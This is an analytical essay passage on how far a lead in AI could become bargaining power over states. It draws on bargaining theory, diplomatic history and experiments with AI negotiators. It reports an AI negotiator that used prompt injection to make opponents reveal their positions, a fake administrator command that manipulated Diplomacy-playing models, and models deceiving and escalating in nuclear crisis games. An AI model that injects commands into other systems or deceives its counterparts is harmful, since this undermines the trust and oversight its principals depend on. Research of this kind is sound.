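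**Open-weight models** solve more of the problem. A ministry that runs one on its own computers keeps its questions private, and the supplier cannot switch it off. These models are not as good as the best closed ones, and they can carry hidden faults. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not establish that anyone had intended this. A government with enough skill could post-train a model itself, which looks promising because six of the seven models that Bladon and Bent tested were nearly neutral before post-training.

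**Audits** can catch a persistent tilt. An auditor can submit the same question twice with the countries' names swapped, or have experts redo a random sample of the advice. If the experts recheck 5% of memos and recognise every tilted memo they recheck, a supplier that tilts 50 memos has a 92% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but one that tilts a single important memo has only a 5% chance. A ministry should therefore recheck the advice on all its most important decisions, and repeat its general tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

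All these defences depend on keeping experts who can tell which of two conflicting answers is better. Japan sent students abroad while it employed foreigners, and by the 1890s Japanese specialists had replaced most of the foreigners. Small countries could share the cost of keeping experts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some choice. The experts would also need to keep doing some analysis without AI, or their skills might decline, as the Polish doctors' skills seem to have. This practice would be hard to defend in a budget review, because the foreign system would usually do the same work faster and better.

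## How much negotiating skill counts against power and resolve

A government that keeps its own experts and distrusts foreign advice may still want things that an AI leader can offer, so the leader can try to negotiate with it. The terms will depend partly on skill, but also on what each side would have without a deal and on resolve, a party's willingness to accept losses rather than concede. Theory and history both suggest that skill helps most in finding deals that benefit both sides and in keeping opponents from uniting. It helps much less in taking a larger share from an opponent who can manage without a deal.

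### The surplus as a limit on skill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI leader and a rival have 100 to divide. If the talks fail, the leader gets 50 and the rival gets 20. These are their outside options, so an agreement yields a surplus of 100 − 50 − 20 = 30.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a surplus. He showed that only one division satisfies four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats identical parties identically, it doesn't depend on the units used for each side's gains, and it stays the same if options that the parties would not have chosen disappear. That division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options:

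(x − 50) × (y − 20), where x + y = 100.

The product is largest when each side gains 15, so the leader gets 65 and the rival 35.

This solution assumes that both sides are equally skilled. A perfect negotiator would take the whole surplus and leave the rival with 20, just enough to make it sign. The table compares perfect negotiation with other ways of changing the result, assuming that the two sides otherwise split the surplus equally.

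| Change | Surplus | Leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Leader negotiates perfectly | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Leader's outside option rises from 50 to 70 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival's outside option falls from 20 to 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Rival wrongly believes the leader's outside option is 70 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| A new trade adds 20 to the total | 50 | 75 | 45 |

A better outside option gives the leader 75 even without negotiating skill. However well it negotiates, the leader cannot get more than 80 while the rival knows it can have 20 without a deal. To get more, the leader has to worsen the rival's outside option, mislead the rival about it, or find a trade that enlarges the total.

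Only the trade leaves the rival better off, so the rival has no reason to resist it. Trades are possible because the parties value things differently. A country might care little about a disused harbour and a great deal about cheap medical research, while the AI leader has the opposite priorities. An AI that could compare thousands of such combinations might find deals that human diplomats miss. But part of the leader's gain would come from having valuable AI services to sell, rather than from its skill in selling them.

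### Patience and commitment

Nash's solution does not describe how the parties reach a deal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein did so in 1982 with a model in which they take turns making offers and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement. Suppose the leader values a deal one round later at 95% of a deal now, and the rival values it at 90%. If the leader makes the first offer, its share of the surplus is

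(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 69%.

If the rival goes first, the leader still gets about 66% of the surplus. A small difference in patience therefore gives the leader about twice its rival's share.

An AI leader would be patient if its new factories were about to improve what it could get without a deal, and impatient if its rivals were catching up. A skilled negotiator might hide the impatience, but rivals could often infer it from public facts about both sides' AI.

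In some versions of Rubinstein's model, an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what its owner would get by continuing to bargain. Two equally patient parties dividing 100 would each get about 50, so an outside option of 50 would add almost nothing to the leader's share, while one of 70 would raise it to 70. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this prediction in a laboratory in 1989, and it fitted their participants' behaviour better than an equal split of the surplus did. A skilled negotiator would therefore gain little by threatening to leave for an alternative that everyone can see is mediocre.

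Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. If the leader's president credibly promises to resign rather than accept less than 78 of the 100, the rival must choose between 22 and its outside option of 20. The tactic fails if the rival has already promised its own voters at least 30, since the two promises add up to more than 100. It also requires something that binds the president, such as a law or a reputation she needs to keep. Eloquence is a poor substitute, because an eloquent president could also explain away a broken promise.

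### Bluffing and the reading of resolve

War is costly, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and they can fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 to fighting.

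They may miss such a deal partly because each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and each can gain by exaggerating them. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

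Honest information can be just as hard to convey. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia thought it would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

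A signal of resolve is convincing only if a less determined state would be reluctant to send it. Fearon gives mobilising troops, building weapons and signing alliances as examples. A better speaker cannot replace these signals with words, and some of them make war more likely.

A negotiator who listens better may have more to gain. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether its rival would accept 20 or would hold out for 40, and thinks the two equally likely. If the leader demands 80, it succeeds half the time and otherwise gets its outside option of 50, for an average of 65. That is better than demanding 60, which the rival would always accept, so the leader does best to demand 80 even though the talks then fail half the time. If it knew how much the rival would accept, it would average 70 and the talks would never fail.

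An AI might learn this from budgets, troop movements and years of speeches, or from the questions a client government asks its AI adviser. But a government sometimes does not know its own resolve. In January 1950 the American secretary of state publicly left South Korea out of the area the United States was committed to defend. In June, after North Korea invaded, the United States went to war to defend the South. Nobody could have discovered that decision in January, because the American government had not yet made it.

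### Promises that a stronger state would break

States may also fail to agree because one of them could not be trusted to keep the deal once it became stronger. This problem remains even if both sides know everything about each other, and it applies to an AI lead, which could make one side much stronger.

The following numbers illustrate Fearon's model. Two states dispute a territory that yields 10 a year, worth 100 today if future income is discounted by 10% a year. A war would cost each side 20. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning this year but only 20% from next year on. A war now is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to it. Next year a war would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so the rising state could then demand the whole territory without provoking a war. The rising state can credibly offer at most this year's income of 10, which is less than 50, so the declining state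 prefers to fight now.

Peace would still be better for both. A permanent 60–40 split would give the declining state 60 and the rising state 40, while they could expect only 50 and 10 from war. The rising state would promise this split now, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state therefore attacks even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime.

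The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's problems, and especially this one, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. If so, the leading state could be attacked before its lead gave it any influence. The rival's fear would also grow as the leader seemed more likely to succeed.

A skilled negotiator could design inspections to expose secret cheating. But inspections cannot stop the rising state from openly demanding new terms once it is strong enough. Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states once gave territory to their rivals to preserve a balance of power. An AI leader could similarly share chips or models. This might secure a peaceful agreement, but the leader would have to give up part of the lead it hoped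 to use.

### Differences among negotiators

Laboratory exercises provide good evidence that some people negotiate consistently better than others. In a 2008 study, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues had each participant negotiate with several partners and found that stable individual differences explained 46% of the variation in their scores. But the participants had comparable positions, so the study did not measure how far skill could make up for a worse outside option.

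According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, highly intelligent participants in these negotiations created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so their overall scores were no better. Creative participants also found clever trades without scoring above average. An AI that was superhuman in intelligence alone might therefore do more to improve deals for both sides than to increase its owner's share.

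A negotiator's results also depend on the partner. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) had twins stand in for each other, so that while two people negotiated, their twins negotiated elsewhere. The pairing of negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than their individual characteristics did, so a negotiator who does well against one person may do badly against another. An AI that could adapt its manner to each partner might avoid this weakness.

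Real negotiations may leave more room for skill than laboratory ones. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013), a review of many studies, found that all three traits predicted negotiation results, and more strongly in the field than in the laboratory. Able people may also get jobs that put them in stronger bargaining positions, which would exaggerate the field results. *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) offers another explanation. When the researchers loosened the usual constraints on bargaining, conscientious people planned more and got better outcomes. Whoever leads in AI could prepare for every meeting far more thoroughly than any foreign ministry.

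There is no agreed way to identify the best negotiators. Smolinski (2023), in *In Search of Master Negotiators*, finds no consensus among scholars on how to measure performance even in classrooms and competitions. Performance is even harder to measure in diplomacy, because each negotiation happens only once.

### Panama and Talleyrand

Weak states sometimes get good terms from strong ones. Habeeb (1988), in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, argues that military strength is a misleading measure of power in such talks. He argues that power depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, what it can achieve on its own, and how many workable alternatives it has. Most of these factors concern outside options and resolve, so a weak state's success does not necessarily mean that its diplomats were more skilful.

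Panama's recovery of its canal is a leading example. A 1903 treaty had given the United States control of the Canal Zone "in perpetuity". Habeeb and Zartman, in *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, trace the dispute from deadly riots in January 1964 to a new treaty in 1977, which promised Panama the canal by the end of 1999. Panama could not have taken the canal by force, but it could make the canal unpleasant for the United States to keep, since saboteurs could easily close it and the riots had shown how hostile the population was.

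Omar Torrijos, Panama's military ruler, also used diplomacy skilfully, and it worked by making refusal worse for the United States. In 1973 he got the UN Security Council to meet in Panama City, where the United States had to veto a resolution supporting Panama's claims. The canal had also become less valuable to the US Navy, whose largest carriers did not fit through it, so the United States had less reason to defend its control.

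Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand, France's foreign minister, had less bargaining power at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 than the four powers that had just defeated Napoleon. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia planned to settle the main territorial questions without France. Talleyrand took up the complaints of smaller states and argued that the four had no legal right to decide for everyone.

His opportunity came when Russia claimed most of Poland and Prussia claimed all of Saxony. Austria and Britain objected, and on 3 January 1815 they signed a secret defensive treaty with France in which each promised 150,000 troops. France joined the inner committee within days, and Prussia had to settle for part of Saxony, with about two-fifths of the Saxon population.

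A less able diplomat than Talleyrand might have missed the chance to split an enemy coalition into two opposing camps. But he did not create the quarrel over Poland and Saxony, Austria and Britain wanted the French army on their side as well as his arguments, and France gained no territory. His gains did not survive a change in the military situation. Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815 and lost at Waterloo in June, and in November the allies imposed a new treaty that reduced France's borders and required it to pay an indemnity of 700 million francs and accept an army of occupation.

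### Brokers and governments in European treaties

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often skill matters, because historians seldom write about brilliant diplomacy that changed nothing. Moravcsik (1999), in *A New Statecraft?*, reduced this problem by comparing five major negotiations that built the European Community between the 1950s and the 1990s. He examined the work of the Community's own officials, such as Jean Monnet and Jacques Delors, whom many writers credit with the agreements. These officials could not vote, offer money or make threats, so they could rely only on ideas and information.

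Moravcsik found that interventions by officials such as Monnet and Delors were generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". Monnet at first opposed the common market and promoted an atomic energy agency instead. In the Maastricht talks on a common currency, Delors sided with France and Italy against several German proposals, but Germany got its way on nearly all of them. Delors later called his lack of influence over these terms his "greatest surprise".

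Officials made a difference in only one case, the Single European Act of the 1980s. They gathered scattered ideas for removing trade barriers into a programme of nearly 300 measures, which no government had done because the work was split among many ministries. This made the agreement more efficient but did not change which countries gained most. Similarly, intelligent negotiators in laboratory studies increased the total value of deals without claiming a larger share of it.

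Governments needed little help because they already had large, experienced staffs and knew one another's interests well. Moravcsik doubts that democratic leaders can often hide their real preferences, which would also limit the value of an AI that reads resolve. But he accepts that outsiders can have influence when they have important information that governments lack. A large capability lead might put an outsider in that position much more often than Monnet or Delors could manage. The actor leading in AI would also have resources of its own, so the failures of officials who had skill without power are weaker evidence about what skill and power can achieve together.

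Studies of lawmaking in the Council of the European Union, where member governments negotiate, offer little evidence that negotiating skill affects outcomes, and not much more that power does. Researchers typically ask officials where each government stood on a scale from 0 to 100, then measure how close the outcome was to that position. Robert Thomson's *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011) found no consistent winners or losers among the member states. Magnus Lundgren, Stefanie Bailer and colleagues (2019) found much the same in the eurozone reforms that followed its debt crisis. Governments did better when they took central positions, and economic power seemed to matter little.

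This measure can confuse success with luck. If the outcome is 50, a government whose initial position was 55 looks successful even if it did nothing, while one whose initial position was 90 looks unsuccessful even if it moved the outcome from 40 to 50. Rivals in AI would also have much less reason to be generous than Council members, who negotiate together constantly and expect to return one another's favours.

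### Power and resolve in crises

When states threaten force, resolve often seems to matter more than strength. Zeev Maoz (1983) compared disputes from 1816 to 1976 and found that relative resolve predicted the winner better than relative military capability did. But resolve is hard to measure separately from behaviour. Researchers may call a state determined because it stood firm, which makes it hard to tell whether determination is why it won.

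Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) considers why threats against much weaker states often fail. A weak state may resist a modest demand because giving in would invite larger ones later. The stronger the challenger, the more likely it is to make further demands. An AI leader's growing power could therefore make other governments less willing to grant even small requests.

A skilled negotiator might help by asking for less, or by offering the target something that makes a concession look like an exchange. But the target would still need a reason to believe that the demands would stop, and the leader could not easily give it one while its own power was growing.

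### Bismarck and the Prussian army

Otto von Bismarck, the namesake of Amodei's "virtual Bismarck", is the usual example of a diplomat who changed the balance of power. When he became Prussia's chief minister in 1862, Austria dominated the German states. By 1871 Prussia had defeated Austria and France and led a united German Empire.

Bismarck's diplomacy determined how many enemies Prussia had to fight at once. Before attacking Austria in 1866, he made an alliance with Italy that forced Austria to divide its army, and he encouraged the French emperor, Napoleon III, to hope for a reward if France stayed neutral. After the victory he persuaded a reluctant King Wilhelm to take no land from Austria, which made it easier for Austria to stay neutral in Prussia's next war.

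In July 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram about the Prussian king's meeting with the French ambassador so that each seemed to have insulted the other. France declared war six days later, which made it look like the aggressor. Bismarck then had *The Times* of London publish an earlier French proposal to annex Belgium, which turned British opinion against France.

The army turned these openings into victories. A reform had raised Prussia's yearly intake of conscripts from about 40,000 to 63,000, its infantry could reload much faster than Austria's, and its general staff used railways to assemble troops quickly. Prussia beat the main Austrian army at Königgrätz within three weeks of the war's start. In 1870 it captured Napoleon III at Sedan about six weeks after he declared war. Winning quickly also left neutral states little time to reconsider their neutrality.

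An episode from 1850 suggests what Prussia could achieve without such an army. Prussia tried to form a union of German states under its leadership, but backed down rather than fight when Austria objected with Russian support. Bismarck's skill and luck may have been necessary to do better in the 1860s, since French intervention could have ruined his plans, but they would not have been sufficient. An AI leader with a system as skilled as Bismarck but no comparable force would be closer to Prussia's position in 1850 than in 1866.

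Bismarck was less successful at calming the fears his victories created. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, partly at the generals' urging, which gave France a lasting grievance. For the next two decades he tried to keep France from gaining allies. When German newspapers hinted at another war in 1875, Britain and Russia warned Berlin against it. In 1887 he signed a secret treaty with Russia, but that year he also stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, which pushed Russia towards lenders in Paris.

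Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in March 1890, and Bismarck's successors let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse that June. By 1894 France and Russia were allies, and Germany faced a possible war on two fronts. Admirers conclude that his alliance system needed someone of his skill to run it, while critics conclude that it was already failing. An AI adviser would not retire, which would address the admirers' concern, but it would have the same difficulty Bismarck had in reassuring countries that had good reason to fear its owner.

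### Agreements must also pass at home

Leaders who reach a deal may be unable to get it approved. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with legislators, voters and interest groups at home. He calls the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

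In the example with 100 to divide, the two heads of government would accept any deal that gave the AI leader between 50 and 80. If the AI leader's legislature insists on at least 72 for its side and the rival's parliament insists on at least 25 for its own, only deals that give the AI leader between 72 and 75 can pass. If the rival's parliament raises its minimum to 30, no deal can pass, although both heads of government would still gain from one.

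A government that can get few deals approved at home can have an advantage in bargaining, as Schelling's argument about commitment implies. In 1978 and 1979, the German central bank and public opinion left Germany's chancellor little room to compromise over a system for stabilising European exchange rates. Moravcsik concludes that these constraints moved the result closer to what Germany wanted. A weak government with a stubborn parliament may likewise get better terms from an AI leader than a ruler who needs no one's approval.

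Ratification can depend on very few votes. The US Senate approved each of the two Panama Canal treaties by 68 to 32 in 1978, one vote more than necessary, after President Carter's staff had spent months winning over individual senators. In June 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty, and they accepted it the next year only after Denmark gained exemptions from some of its terms. An AI that could predict which clauses would lose votes might write treaties that pass more easily, but negotiating with a minister would not remove the public demands that the minister had to satisfy.

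Governments can sometimes avoid ratification. The French and German leaders negotiated the exchange-rate system largely in secret and adopted it through a resolution of European leaders, partly to limit opposition at home. Whoever leads in AI could seek similar arrangements with friendly presidents and prime ministers. Such agreements are quicker to make than treaties, but a later government can usually abandon them more easily.

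## How well AI systems negotiate

In experiments, stronger AI models get better terms than weaker ones, but the gains so far are modest. When AI agents traded used goods for employees of the AI company Anthropic, the stronger of two models sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Most of the other evidence comes from board games, practice negotiations and simulated nuclear crises.

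### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and they do not have to keep their promises. The powers start fairly evenly matched, so a player needs allies to advance and usually has to betray some of them to win.

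In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that could play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages that fitted those moves. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generally did not lie about its plans, for a good strategic reason. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

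These results do not show whether Cicero won by talking or by planning. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance.

The researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it.

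| Who made the suggestion | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero persuaded humans about half as often as other humans did, but it was also harder to persuade. Humans suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Yet Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than the humans did, although the software that detected broken promises was wrong about half the time.

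In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another. Copies that could discuss their moves finished with only about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's success therefore came mostly from planning rather than talking.

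Cicero's weak persuasion is little evidence of how persuasive current AI is, however. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and later models have out-argued champion debaters.

### General-purpose models at the same game

Human Diplomacy players who negotiate more tend to do better. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from online games between humans. They found that players gained more supply centres in game years when they discussed specific moves, built rapport or gave reasons. Discussing specific moves was the best predictor. But predictions based on these tactics were right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Good planners may also have more moves worth discussing, so the link may not be causal.

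Newer AI models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher. Rewriting the instructions to encourage attacks also raised Devstral-Small's win rate from three games in ten to nine in ten.

Negotiation seemed to reduce the advantage of the strongest player. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, a Chinese model, by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If that is right, a leader in AI that negotiates well might gain allies whose interests it then has to respect. The sample was small, though, and no humans played.

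### Warmth and dominance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on AI bargaining. The researchers, including a team at MIT, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to compete by writing instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. Each negotiator faced every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

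The negotiations covered three scenarios. In the sale of a chair, price was the only issue, so whatever one side gained, the other lost. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These involved several issues, and both sides could gain by trading concessions. Another AI model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and pursuing one's own interests).

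| Result | Warmer negotiators | More dominant negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No clear difference |
| Value created for both sides | More overall, but no clear difference once they had a deal | Less once they had a deal |
| Value claimed for themselves | More overall, but less once they had a deal | More once they had a deal |

The results for value created, and warm negotiators' overall gain in value claimed, come from the scenarios with several issues.

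Warmth helped because it kept talks from failing. In an invented example, a warm negotiator reaches a deal 80% of the time and gets 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and gets 60 points. If failed talks earn nothing, the warm negotiator averages 40 points and the cold one 36. But if both got 30 points whenever talks failed, the cold negotiator would average 48 and the warm one 46. An AI leader that can do well without a deal may therefore have less reason to be agreeable.

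Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The AI negotiator with the best overall results prepared in detail before it spoke, working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It kept this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 1% for value created and the top 7% for value claimed. In laboratory studies, by contrast, highly intelligent people created more value but claimed slightly less of it. Careful preparation might let an AI both create and claim value well.

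The AI negotiator that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, a technique that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made the opposing AI reveal its bargaining position. Its opponents rated the experience of negotiating with it among the worst.

### Negotiating with people

The competition also tested the AI negotiators against humans. At the time of the report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, about six for each set of instructions. The researchers wanted at least 100 for each set, so they could not yet rank the negotiators by how well they did against humans. Humans and AI systems tended to agree on whether a negotiation had been satisfying, with a correlation of 0.54, so warmth may work on people as well.

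Companies already use AI to negotiate with professionals who have their own income at stake. In 2022 Walmart introduced a system from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually. Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* that year that the system reached agreements with 64% of suppliers in a Canadian pilot and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. But Walmart is one of the world's largest retailers, and the pilot did not separate its buying power from the system's skill. The system also predates today's language models.

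### A stronger model against a weaker one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a capability lead is worth in bargaining. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in a marketplace for their belongings. An AI interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the employees.

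The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

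| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |

The price differences are 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that gap may partly reflect differences in the items sold.

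A small change in price can mean a larger change in how the two sides divide the surplus. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30, so the surplus is $20. If both use Opus and agree on $20, each gains $10. If the buyer uses Haiku instead, the estimates imply a price of $22.45. The seller's share then rises from 50% to about 62%, and the buyer's falls to about 38%. The buyer still gains from the deal, because they can refuse to pay more than $30.

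Employees represented by the weaker model do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. But these deals were for the employees' own used goods, where a difference of a few dollars is easy to miss. A finance ministry would have experts to compare a proposed loan with similar ones, but it would have more trouble judging a deal with no precedent, such as an exchange of military bases for access to a new AI system.

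Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and cites Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who reached similar conclusions about the advantage of larger models. But the negotiation competition suggests that instructions can also matter a great deal, at least when people have time to refine them, whereas the employees' interviews lasted less than ten minutes. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

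These results are hard to translate into a capability lead measured in months. Opus and Haiku belonged to the same generation and differed mainly in size and cost, so a rival could have closed this gap by paying for the larger model. An AI leader that kept its best model to itself might have a more lasting advantage. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, which gave them little reason to bargain as hard as rival states would.

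### Simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis, states bargain with threats as well as offers, and they have to guess whether their opponents mean what they say. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash do this in 21 games, in which they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

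Deception was common. On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude kept its word on 84% of its low-level actions, but on more serious ones, including the use of nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it. Claude's early reliability may have made its later announcements more believable.

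The models generally read their opponents well until circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, partly because opponents learned that it rarely escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn and expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted restraint. A model that has studied years of a government's behaviour could make the same mistake, because a government facing defeat may do things it has never done before. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

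The models escalated often, and their threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from an alert to an attack, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. If real AI advisers behaved like this, a capability lead could produce more dangerous crises without more concessions.

But the game gave the models little reason to compromise. Every match had a winner and a loser, whereas real states can often find terms that both prefer to fighting. The models also played assigned characters, one of them a risk-taking leader, and no humans played the same games for comparison. An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), notes that humans in similar war games tend to be more cautious. It suggests that models may have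 learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which discusses escalation more than de-escalation, but it did not test this.

Models seem much more willing to cooperate when someone asks them for advice. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, contains 400 foreign policy scenarios. In scenarios about joining, keeping or enforcing agreements, every model recommended the cooperative option more than 75% of the time to each of five major powers. In scenarios where the only choice was whether to use force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When the models could also recommend a threat of force as a middle option, some often chose that instead.

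Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures a model's tendencies but not its skill. Knowing those tendencies could still help an opponent. A government that knew which model another country's foreign ministry consulted could ask that model the same question and estimate what advice the ministry would get. A leader in AI that supplied the model would be especially well placed to do this.

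### What the experiments leave out

**Repeated dealings** could make exploiting an opponent much less worthwhile. The competition counted each negotiation separately, so the agent that used prompt injection could exploit its opponents without losing future deals. A foreign ministry would remember such treatment and might warn other governments. In the Diplomacy games, humans lied to Cicero more often than to one another, perhaps because they thought it would not hold a grudge. A state negotiating through AI might need to show that it remembers and punishes broken promises.

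**Domestic audiences** were absent from these tests. An AI agent in Anthropic's market could close a deal without even its owner's consent, but many treaties need a legislature's approval. An AI negotiating a treaty might therefore do better to leave the other side a larger share, as the warm negotiators did.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could design an agreement that a weaker state would trust the state leading in AI to keep as its lead grew. Anthropic's employees had agreed to honour their agents' deals, so enforcement was unnecessary, and Diplomacy has no way to make players keep their promises.

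**Opponents had AI help of their own** in Anthropic's market, but their agents bargained without human help. A foreign ministry would more likely combine a somewhat weaker AI with human diplomats. The AI could catch bad terms, and the diplomats could reject its advice. This might remove much of the AI leader's advantage, since the weaker side would have time to analyse each proposal before replying.

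Such help could also create a weakness. Duffy and colleagues had one model in a Diplomacy game try to win over opponents that all considered it an enemy. A fake command from an administrator was about as likely to succeed as the best ordinary approach, and it improved relations more than twice as much. The targets were copies of a small model with no instructions about resisting such tricks. Still, a government that let its AI bargain unsupervised could be exposed to this attack. Diplomats who read the messages themselves would probably recognise the fake command.

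## Detection, attribution and backlash against covert influence

A government that cannot get what it wants by negotiating may try to change opinion in the other country without revealing its role. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often covert, to shape opinion or decisions in another society. How much secrecy helps depends on whether anyone notices the campaign, whether investigators can identify who is behind it, and whether exposure undoes its effect. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have found had small audiences. Much less is known about what happens to people's opinions once they learn that a campaign deceived them.

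### Campaigns that investigators have found

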